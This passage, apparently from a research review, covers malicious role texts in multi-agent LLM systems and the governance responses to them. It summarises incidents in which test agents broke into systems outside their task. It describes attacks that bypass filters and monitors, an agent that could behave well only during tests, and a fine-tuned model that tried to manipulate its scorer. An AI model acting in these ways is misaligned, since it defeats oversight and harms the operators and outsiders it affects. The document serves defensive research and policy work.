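These rates apply only to that test. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found what earlier ones had left behind. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

Incident reports also can't show what a malicious role would have added, because they include no runs that differ only in the role text. The nearest comparison comes from preliminary experiments in which OpenAI made a change in the safer direction. It gave its models the software and system prompt from its coding product Codex, which tells agents to stay within bounds. Their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Because the software and the prompt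 changed together, the experiments don't show how much of the fall came from the prompt.

None of the three incidents began with a deliberately assigned malicious persona. The agents at OpenAI and AISI were assigned to find and exploit weaknesses, but their instructions did not give them harmful traits or tell them to attack outsiders. Both of those incidents happened during tests, while GTG-1002 happened in real use, and the malicious people behind it relied on making each agent's work look legitimate.

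Three incidents are too few to show that nobody uses malicious personas. A case involving one might also be hard to recognise, because investigators would need to see the agents' role texts as well as the damage. OpenAI and AISI could examine their own agents' instructions, but a company attacked by someone else's agents usually could not.

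## Defences that have been measured

Researchers have tested defences that act on the role texts agents read, the instructions that come with a job, or the messages agents exchange. Some of these defences removed most of the measured harm. However, few of the tests used an attacker who knew about the defence, and several did not measure the defence's effect on the team's ordinary work.

### Checking and rewriting role texts

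In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian and colleagues proposed three defences but did not measure them. A role filter would screen system prompts for harmful content before agents received them. Alignment training for agent teams would extend models' safety training to agents that play roles and work together. Output filters would check programs and documents as well as prose, since teams produce all three.

The nearest thing to a tested role filter is the doctor agent, which rewrites the role text of any agent with a high score on a questionnaire about dark traits. Zhang and colleagues compared it with other defences on AutoGen, using their combined attack on role texts and user input. Each cell gives the process danger rate, then the joint danger rate in the third and last round:

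| Defence | Harmless tasks | Dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% / 45.0% | 98.4% / 21.5% |
| Llama Guard | 98.3% / 45.0% | 49.2% / 13.8% |
| GPT-4 filter | 83.3% / 38.3% | 4.6% / 0.0% |
| Police agent | 100.0% / 15.0% | 98.4% / 4.6% |
| Doctor agent | 21.6% / 0.0% | 26.2% / 1.5% |

With the doctor, some dangerous behavior remained in 13 of the 60 harmless tasks (22%). AutoGen's normal roles had a rate of 2.0% on the full set of harmless tasks, so the doctor did not remove all the harm the persona had added. On dangerous tasks, the rate with the doctor was 26.2%, no higher than the 31.2% with normal roles.

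The doctor edits only role texts, yet hostile text in the user's input alone had caused dangerous behavior in all 60 harmless tasks. The new role texts therefore probably helped the agents resist the persona when it arrived in the user's message, in addition to deleting it from their roles.

The questionnaire's pass mark is puzzling because normal AutoGen agents would fail it. The doctor is supposed to keep rewriting until an agent scores below 20, but normal agents average about 32. The treated agents averaged 44 on harmless tasks and 41 on dangerous ones, so either the loop often stopped before they passed or their scores rose again afterwards.

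The police agent criticises dangerous output only after another agent has produced it. By then the task already counts towards the process danger rate, which stayed at 100% on harmless tasks. The criticism did reduce danger in later rounds. Joint danger fell from 41.6% in the first round to 15.0% in the third, compared with a fall from 50.0% to 45.0% without the police agent. This helps if the agents are still discussing a plan, but not if one of them has already taken a harmful action, such as deleting a file.

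Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify harmful text, and the GPT-4 filter screened the user's input. Llama Guard caught 49.2% of attacks on dangerous tasks but only one of the 60 attacks on harmless tasks. GPT-4 caught ten of those 60. A description of a cruel character attached to an ordinary task is apparently much harder to classify than a harmful request. Neither filter examined role texts, so an attack that changed only those would have bypassed both.

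### Safety rules in requests and roles

Wang and colleagues tested a written list of safety rules against hidden malicious functions in software. As noted earlier, they placed the rules on the opposite side from the attack. The rates with rules below come from subtracting the published reductions:

| Framework | Compromised agents, rules in the request | Malicious user, rules in the roles |
|---|---|---|
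| ChatDev | 71% → 26% | 93% → 20% |
| MetaGPT | 84% → 77% | 45% → 5% |
| AgentVerse | 45% → 3% | 71% → 22% |

The reductions with compromised agents were 45, 7 and 42 percentage points. The paper gives these figures with a percent sign and does not specify whether they are points or relative changes, but its refusal figures show that they are points. With a malicious user, ChatDev's rate of refusals and harmless programs started at 1.7% and "increased by 72%". A relative increase of 72% would raise the rate only to 2.9%, far too little to match the large fall in successful attacks.

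Wang and colleagues conclude that rules in the agents' roles protect much better than rules in the user's request. One likely reason is that an agent reads its role text on every turn but sees the user's request only if the framework passes it on. In MetaGPT, the engineer may therefore never see the user's rules. Compromised agents also have role texts that order them to do what the user's rules forbid.

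The size of the difference is uncertain. The comparison favours rules in role texts, because the figures for malicious users come from the best of seven ways to place the rules, while those for compromised agents come from the most damaging of seven attacks. In AgentVerse, rules in the user's request removed a larger share of successful attacks than rules in role texts, 93% compared with 69%.

Protecting a few agents against malicious users worked nearly as well as protecting all of them. The most useful single group to protect was the design agents in MetaGPT, the testing agents in ChatDev and the coding agents in AgentVerse. MetaGPT's result makes sense because its design agents receive the request first and can stop it.

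Zhu and colleagues also put safety text in role prompts, tailoring it to the team's field. By the eighth round, their attack's success rate was 6.5% with the safety text and 77.1% without it. With the text, the rate was 6.1% in the first round, when only the starting agent was active. This suggests that the starting agent still complied about 30% of the time, but the harm evidently did not spread to the other agents.

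### Monitoring and correcting messages

A monitor can catch a hostile agent whose role text nobody has inspected. The guardian agent tested by Nöther and colleagues intercepts messages between agents and ends the whole job as soon as it judges that one of them is hostile. The paper gives relative reductions in attack success. The last column applies them to the rate of success from at least one position in the team:

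| Model | Relative reduction | Success without guardian | Estimated success with guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 62.8% | 58.7% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1% | 81.7% | 37% |
| Command-R | 29.9% | 48.6% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.7% | 75.5% | 55% |

The guardian helped GPT-4.1 teams least, and more than half of the attacks on them would still succeed. The hostile agent in those teams also ran on GPT-4.1, so it may have written more convincing messages than the weaker models did. In debates, the reduction was at most 33% for any model. A hostile debater argues for a wrong answer, which a monitor can easily mistake for an honest error.

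Ending the job prevents further harm, but the user loses the work. A false alarm also loses the user's work, and one becomes more likely as the conversation gets longer. If a guardian wrongly flagged 1% of normal messages, independently of one another, it would stop about 39% of normal 50-message jobs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The monitor used by Zhu and colleagues issues a warning instead of ending the job. A language model ranks the agents by importance, based on their roles and positions in the team, and the monitor checks the more important ones more often. The monitor reduced attack success in the eighth round from 77.1% to 9.0%, almost as much as the safety text did. The safety text uses less compute because it needs no extra agent while the team is working.

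Huang and colleagues tried to repair faulty messages. Their Challenger is an addition to every agent's role text that lets it question the others' work, and their Inspector is an extra agent that checks and corrects messages. In Self-collaboration, where a faulty coder had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3, using both defences raised it to 75.0:

```
share of the loss recovered = (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) ≈ 96.4%
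```

The score measures whether code is correct, but not whether it is harmless. An Inspector might still leave a working hidden function in place, as the testers did in the experiments by Bowers and colleagues.

A more detailed way to correct messages comes from Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*. The method, STAR, has four steps:

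1. It splits each agent's message into sentences.
2. A language model labels each sentence true or false, gives its confidence, and writes a correction for each false one.
3. STAR adds up the confidence scores of the false sentences. If the total exceeds a threshold, it treats the agent as suspicious and adds the corrections to its message.
4. It excludes suspicious agents from the final vote.

An agent with two false sentences, at confidence 0.9 and 0.4, would therefore have a suspicion score of 1.3.

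Luo and colleagues tested STAR on teams of five, two of them malicious, that discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. Harm here means a wrong answer. They also retested Challenger and Inspector, along with three other defences. ARGUS uses a reviewer agent to find and correct false claims, while BlindGuard and G-Safeguard use a model of the team's connections to identify suspicious agents and isolate them. The gains below are averages over three models, three sets of questions and two kinds of attack:

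| Defence | Gain in correct answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17,707 |
| Challenger and Inspector | 12.5 points | 24,720 |
| ARGUS | 15.5 points | 135,630 |
| BlindGuard | 19.0 points | Not reported |
| G-Safeguard | 24.9 points | Not reported |
| STAR | 36.8 points | 36,029 |

STAR raised the share of correct answers from 33.0% to 69.8%. Removing the corrections lowered that share to 45.0%, while removing the change to the vote lowered it only to 63.8%. This fits how the vote works, since three normal agents can outvote two malicious ones if they agree on the right answer. The attack therefore has to work mostly through persuasion, which the corrections counter.

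STAR uses a model that corrects false sentences, so some of its gain might come from fixing the team's ordinary mistakes rather than from countering the attack. The main comparison doesn't test this because it has no run without malicious agents. STAR identified more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, but that figure doesn't show how often it suspected normal ones.

The modest gain from Challenger and Inspector is consistent with their earlier success because the two studies used different setups. Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent in a programming team, where other agents could check the code against the task. Luo and colleagues used two agents that argued for a chosen wrong answer, often on questions of fact that the others could not look up.

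### The cost in normal work

A team of agents can become safer by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in a simulated research laboratory with seven agents. None of the agents had a malicious role. An attacker sent one of them a message designed to make the team destroy equipment, and the agents could pass the instruction on to each other.

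The researchers compared two kinds of defence. Safety instructions in the system prompt told agents to beware of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" were false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious message and handled it safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also tried to stop the message from spreading. To measure cooperation, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how often they accepted:

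| Defence | Attack failed | Harmless instruction accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine and the active instructions had similar safety results. Each figure in the middle column covers 180 simulations, so the two differ by only four runs. The vaccines scored clearly better on cooperation. The passive vaccine's smaller safety gain over no defence could be due to chance.

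The results behind these averages differ widely between models. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, active instructions stopped the attack in all 36 runs, up from 29 without a defence, but acceptance of harmless instructions fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. With GPT-3.5, the same instructions reduced the number of runs in which the attack failed from 31 to 24. With GPT-4o-mini, the passive vaccine did not improve safety, but the active vaccine raised it from 50.0% to 86.1%.

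Peigné and colleagues point out that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for good teamwork, since a team might reject strange instructions and still do its usual job well. The monitoring and repair studies measured ordinary work more directly. The guardian agent did not significantly change the quality of work when no agent was hostile. Challenger and Inspector together left Self-collaboration's normal score almost unchanged, at 76.8 compared with 76.2.

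Wang et al. measured software quality only without their safety rules. One rule forbids programs from sending private information, including whatever the user types, to any outside destination. This would block spyware but, taken literally, would also block a chat program or a contact form. Zhang et al. and Zhu et al. report how much their defences reduced harm, but not how well the protected teams did ordinary tasks.

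### Attackers who know about the defence

Of these defences, only the GPT-4 filter is reported to have been tested against an attack written to get past it. On dangerous tasks, the loss of detection described earlier undid nearly all of the filter's benefit, and the process danger rate rose from 4.6% to 89.2%. On harmless tasks, the filter's detection rate fell from 16.7% to zero.

The attackers in the STAR experiments adapted to each other but not to the defence. Before each reply, a language model judged whether the other malicious agent's argument was strong. If it was, the attacker supported it; if not, the attacker offered a new one. Without a defence, this cooperation reduced the share of correct answers from 35.7% to 30.3%. With STAR, teams answered about 70% correctly whether the attackers cooperated or not.

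In two of the studies, the defenders had advance knowledge of the attack. Wang and colleagues wrote rules that closely match the malicious functions in their test. Zhu and colleagues chose their safety text using the same classification of fields that they used to design the attack. Both defences might do worse against a kind of harm that the researchers had not listed. Peigné and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the attack's goal out of their safety instructions and basing the vaccines on different scenarios, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

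## Governance responses that have been proposed

Few rules require a company that runs a team of agents to adopt any of the defences in the previous section. Binding AI law so far deals mainly with developers of the largest models, who don't write the role texts in other people's teams. Nearly all measures aimed at teams of agents are unenforced government guidance or proposals from researchers and non-profit groups.

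### The Australian report

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, published in August 2026 by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Gradient Institute, sets out who can act when connected agents go wrong. The institute's earlier report, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), identified six ways that groups of agents fail. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the new study and released it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. This government-funded research is not law or official guidance, makes no policy recommendations, and does not commit the government to anything.

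They sort deployments by the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents:

| Deployment | Who sets the rules | Why one agent can trust another | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | Coding agents inside one firm |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, by agreement or through a platform | The agreement or platform binds the agents' owners | Buyers' and sellers' agents in an online marketplace |
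| Open environments | No central authority | It can verify some claims, or has no basis for trust | An agent that meets strangers' agents on the web |

Suppose a programmer agent starts hiding a data-stealing function in the software it writes. If one firm governs the whole team, it can read the agent's role text, stop the agent and correct its instructions. If the agent belongs to a partner, the firm usually can't see the role text and depends on rights it negotiated earlier, such as joint testing or shared logs. If the agent belongs to a stranger, the firm can only restrict what its own agents do and accept. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such agent as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems.

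A firm can also misjudge whether its system deals with outside agents. For example, a help desk built for human customers starts doing so as soon as one customer sends an agent.

The report examines four management practices in these settings. Attribution means identifying which agent caused an outcome and who is answerable for it. Authorisation means making sure that each action was approved by someone entitled to approve it. Oversight means that people can see what the agents are doing and step in, and evaluation means testing whether the system is fit for its purpose. All four get harder as agents cross organisational boundaries, because different organisations then own the records, permissions and test results.

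Reid and colleagues do not examine failures in which a person or organisation breaks the governance it agreed to. Their analysis therefore excludes an important case, in which an operator or supplier deliberately writes a malicious role into an agent, although many of their controls would still help the victims. They present the controls as options for each organisation to choose from, and did not measure how well they work.

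Much of the report concerns future developments. In consultations with Australian industry and other firms in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents at once.

### Model developers: testing teams before release

The main proposal for developers is to test models in groups. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems. They propose testing whether agents can work together to bypass safeguards, and whether a group with a malicious member can still cooperate under different network topologies.

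Two models can each look safe in separate tests and still be unsafe together. One experiment combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards had been bypassed. On its own, each model produced the vulnerable code that the researchers wanted in less than 3% of attempts. Together, they did so in 43%.

Claude 2's results in PsySafe showed that testing with harmful requests alone can miss the effect of a malicious persona. A useful release test would therefore also give ordinary tasks to a team of agents with one compromised member.

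Little of this had reached developers' published test results by August 2026. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in system cards, the documents that developers release with new models: basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which models run competing businesses. Neither can measure how a team of models copes with a malicious role.

Developers can't test every team their customers might build. Seven roles, each filled by any one of five models, allow 5⁷ = 78,125 teams even if the role texts stay the same, and each team would need several runs. Rival developers may also have to share agents they consider commercially sensitive. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help coordinate this through AI safety institutes.

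Observing models after release could fill some of the gap. An article in AI Frontiers, based on an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from laboratories, universities, industry and regulators, proposes "model deployment cards" that would report how agents behave in real use. Such a card could record how often a model acted on malicious role texts. It would work best for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer never sees the role text when someone downloads a model and runs it privately.

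### Framework maintainers: safer defaults without a gatekeeper

The measures for maintainers of frameworks such as ChatDev and MetaGPT are all proposals. Several controls that Reid and colleagues recommend would be easiest to build into the framework itself:

- Agents pass work on in fixed forms with named fields instead of free text, so software can check each handover.
- The framework logs every action, message and intermediate result across the whole chain of agents.
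- Every agent has its own identifier, linked to a named person who answers for its configuration.
- Stopping a supervising agent also stops the agents it started.

A role text is part of an agent's configuration, so a natural extension would be to log each change to it. The log could record who made the change, who approved it and a digital fingerprint of the text, which is a short code that changes if even one letter is altered. If hidden functions began to appear in a firm's programs, investigators could quickly check whether somebody had recently edited the programmer agent's role text.

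To protect shared components, Reid and colleagues propose that publishers of agent tools sign their releases cryptographically and that registries withdraw compromised ones. They cite experiments in which attackers got past the defences of four major agent frameworks by hiding instructions in the documentation that agents read before using add-ons called "skills". A signature would show that nobody had altered a tool or role file since its author published it, but the author could still be malicious.

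These measures cannot stop a determined operator, who can copy an open framework and delete the controls. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that open-source agents may be hard to govern or restrict once in use. Safer defaults would still protect users who never change the settings, and would make secret changes by an employee or outsider easier to find.

Maintainers and platform owners can also exclude agents from the services they host. AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, banned OpenAI's o3 after it spread invented information for months. The ban applied only within the Village.

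### Organisations that deploy a team

Organisations that deploy agents have the most official guidance. Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as guidance on deploying agents responsibly. The current edition, version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from 20 May and was updated on 5 June. The first of its four parts covers assessing and bounding risks. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds recommended practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and people's tendency to trust automated output too much.

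Reid and colleagues also recommend *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, official guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. For a list of threats, they point to the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice and has no official authority. They offer both documents, along with Singapore's framework, as groundwork on single agents. Organisations can also use the general AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to assess agent systems.

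Permission controls are the most relevant to BAD-ACTS, where hostile agents got teammates to do what they couldn't do alone. Security specialists call the underlying fault a confused deputy, meaning that an agent with a permission uses it on behalf of one without it. Reid and colleagues propose two remedies. Each agent should pass on only the permissions that the next task needs, and each sensitive action should trigger a new check that the user or organisation authorised it. A messaging agent, for example, would have to confirm that the user wanted an email to a film star before sending it, and another agent's request would not count as authorisation.

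Permissions offer less protection against a compromised programmer agent, because its job is to write code. A permission check would confirm that the agent may edit the file but would not detect the hidden function it put there. A more useful safeguard is an older rule from human organisations that nobody should be able to both start and approve an important action. Reid and colleagues recommend extending this rule to agents. ChatDev weakens this separation because its programmer can change the program late in testing.

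Building a team of agents on several different backbone models may help them catch one another's mistakes, but Reid and colleagues describe a case where this failed. In AI Village, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, a model from another company, then created an empty file with a matching name, and four agents spent four days looking for the list while people told them it didn't exist. If models from different companies can sustain a false belief by accident, a malicious agent could probably exploit the same weakness.

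Human reviewers are a further safeguard, but a fast team of agents can produce more output than reviewers can read. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and secretly adding known faults to see how many the reviewers catch. An organisation worried about malicious roles could include a few altered role texts among those faults.

### Suppliers of third-party agents

A customer who buys an agent may never see its role text, because the supplier treats it as a trade secret. Reid and colleagues describe methods that let an agent prove a claim without revealing the details behind it, such as proving that it has enough money without showing its balance. Their proposal might be extended to let a supplier show that an agent still runs on the role text that an independent auditor approved.

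Reid and colleagues suggest that firms whose agents work together also use contracts to agree on standards of conduct, incident reports and a way to settle disputes. They also propose joint exercises in which the partners place an artificially compromised agent in the shared system and watch how far the damage spreads. Of these proposals, this comes closest to the experiments on malicious roles. Each supplier would also sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature would make it hard for the supplier to disown a record later, though it would not prove that the record is true.

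Many proposals start with identifying agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) calls for standard agent IDs and registries of models, and AI Frontiers argues that IDs would make agents accountable. The need is clear on Moltbook, the social platform for agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. Someone who controls many agents can make a dishonest supplier look popular by having the agents recommend it.

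Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for IDs are ready but that no widely trusted organization issues them. They compare the missing organization to Let's Encrypt, a free service that made secure web connections nearly universal. IDs help a customer identify whom to blame, but no issuer can ensure that a properly registered supplier won't write a malicious role.

Customers can test the agent instead, but a clean result proves little if the harm is rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves on a fraction *q* of tasks, independently each time. The chance that *n* tests all look clean is:

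```
P(no misbehaviour seen) = (1 − q)ⁿ
with q = 0.01:  0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05
```

A customer would need to run about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing any harm from an agent that does harm in 1% of its tasks. An agent instructed to behave well during tests could pass all of them. More generally, Reid and colleagues point out that a test can prove that an agent has a harmful ability but not that it lacks one.

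### What binding law covers

Three laws, one European and two American, apply most directly to developers of the most capable models. The Next Web describes the European Commission's powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), and The Paypers covers both American laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Whom these duties cover | What it requires or allows | Start |
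|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | These powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
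| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | 1 January 2027 |

Someone could download ChatDev, rewrite its role texts so that the agents hide spyware in ordinary programs, and run them on a commercial model whose developer obeys all three laws. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply to this person, who has not developed a frontier model. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models concern the model's provider, and writing a system prompt does not make a customer the provider.

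Other law may still apply. The AI Act has separate rules for certain uses of AI, so a team that screened job applicants could have obligations whatever its role texts contained. Spreading spyware is also a crime in many countries regardless of how someone made it, so the person in the example could face punishment afterwards. But the duties in the table don't require anyone to check the role texts before the team runs.

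The developer might notice the misuse and close the account. But a program that stole one user's files would probably not count as a critical safety incident, so the developer might not have to report it under the RAISE Act. If the person had run a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer could not have stopped them by closing an account.

The AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model's release, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers a test in which agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The answer would affect developers' obligations to the public during tests, but not the person in the example, who uses a model that is already on the market.

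### Liability and incident reporting

Proposals for governments aim to cover the people these laws leave out. Hammond and colleagues identify two difficulties with liability. Nobody may be liable for harm that neither the developer nor the user intended or could reasonably have expected. If several agents contributed to the harm, a court has to divide the responsibility. Joint and several liability, an existing doctrine, could help with the second difficulty by letting the victim claim the full amount from any responsible party.

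When someone deliberately gives an agent a malicious role, the first difficulty is smaller because that person intended the harm. It is harder to decide what the other parties should have done. A firm that bought a compromised agent might be blameless if the malicious role was well hidden, or careless if it gave an unknown agent access to its customers' files. Courts have few cases to guide them on what developers and users ought to expect from agents.

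*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, describes a proposed "safe harbour" that would reduce the liability of deployers who log and disclose what their agents do. To help with malicious roles, the disclosure would have to include role texts and their history as well as the agents' actions. The safe harbour would do little about an operator who planned the harm, because that operator could leave out the incriminating entries.

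The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo, from a Paris workshop with the Brookings Institution, also lists liability, insurance and buyers' contract conditions as incentives. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a software team unless its owner locked the role texts. The memo also recommends evaluating agents together, monitoring them continuously with automatic containment, and reporting incidents before they spread. It leaves open who should do what, the subject of a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026).

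Better incident reports would also improve the evidence. Reid and colleagues observe that public databases mostly record harms that have already made the news, while firms do not disclose failures they discover internally. Nobody can use such records to estimate how often malicious roles occur in practice. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, in *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions*, want Europe to lead on governance and infrastructure because they consider the United Kingdom unregulated and the American position unclear.

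Some measures aim to limit the damage when prevention fails. AI Frontiers proposes restricting agents' access to financial systems so that rogue agents can't acquire large sums. Hammond and colleagues mention circuit breakers like those that pause trading on stock markets. Reid and colleagues warn that nobody has clear legal authority to halt agents across many platforms at once, or protection if businesses interrupted by the halt bring claims.

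### Legitimate uses of malicious roles

A ban on malicious role texts would also stop useful work. A novelist may want an agent to speak as a murderer, and a company may simulate a fraudster to train its staff. Researchers study lying with the game Werewolf, in which some players have to deceive the rest. Reid and colleagues cite a version in which agents with the deceiving role won 70% of games. Safety research needs such roles too. The joint exercises that Reid and colleagues propose depend on a deliberately compromised agent, and to keep a team from agreeing too easily, they recommend adding an agent that argues against the others.

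The argument for controlling the text that describes a malicious role is that it can affect tasks it wasn't written for. In PsySafe, agents with dark traits did harm on almost every harmless task, so a villain written for a story could cause trouble if someone reused the same agent to answer customers. The argument against is that people can't tell what a description is for from its words alone. The same description of a thief could be used in a detective game or given to an agent with access to a bank account.

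The danger of a malicious role depends more on what the agent can access than on its character. A cruel persona in a sealed simulation can produce unpleasant text, while a mildly worded instruction to add one line of code can lead an agent to steal passwords. This favours rules that allow malicious roles in tests and fiction but require isolation from real accounts, a named person in charge and deletion of the role before the agent does other work. Platforms would handle offensive content under their ordinary policies.

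### Publishing attacks

Researchers also have to decide how much of an attack to publish. Publishing all of it lets others check the results, and several published tables on malicious roles contain figures that readers can't explain without the original prompts and outputs. Defenders need realistic attacks too, because a filter can do well against one text and fail against a slightly different one, as the GPT-4 filter in PsySafe did.

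Attackers benefit from the same files and from published tools such as AutoTransform. However, withholding prompts may protect people less than withholding a conventional software exploit, because in the IMBIA tests a bare summary of the secret task was often enough for the attack to work.

Security researchers often report a flaw to the software's maker first and publish it once a fix is available. This works less well for role texts, because agents are supposed to follow their roles and no single update removes the weakness. A compromise is to publish the structure of an attack and its results, and share the working prompts with maintainers and other researchers on request. Hammond and colleagues similarly recommend that companies and AI safety institutes share what they know about weaknesses and coordinate their response.

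Publishing research on attacks may also affect models, because they learn from public text. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that described how to manipulate language models with hidden instructions, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. Without being asked to, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when the prompt indicated that the scorer was another model, and in none when it indicated a person. The effect of any one published paper is probably much smaller, because the invented documents made up all of the fine-tuning data, whereas a paper is a tiny part of what a large model is trained on. Developers could reduce the effect further by removing attack prompts from their training data, which would be easier if researchers marked the files that contain them.
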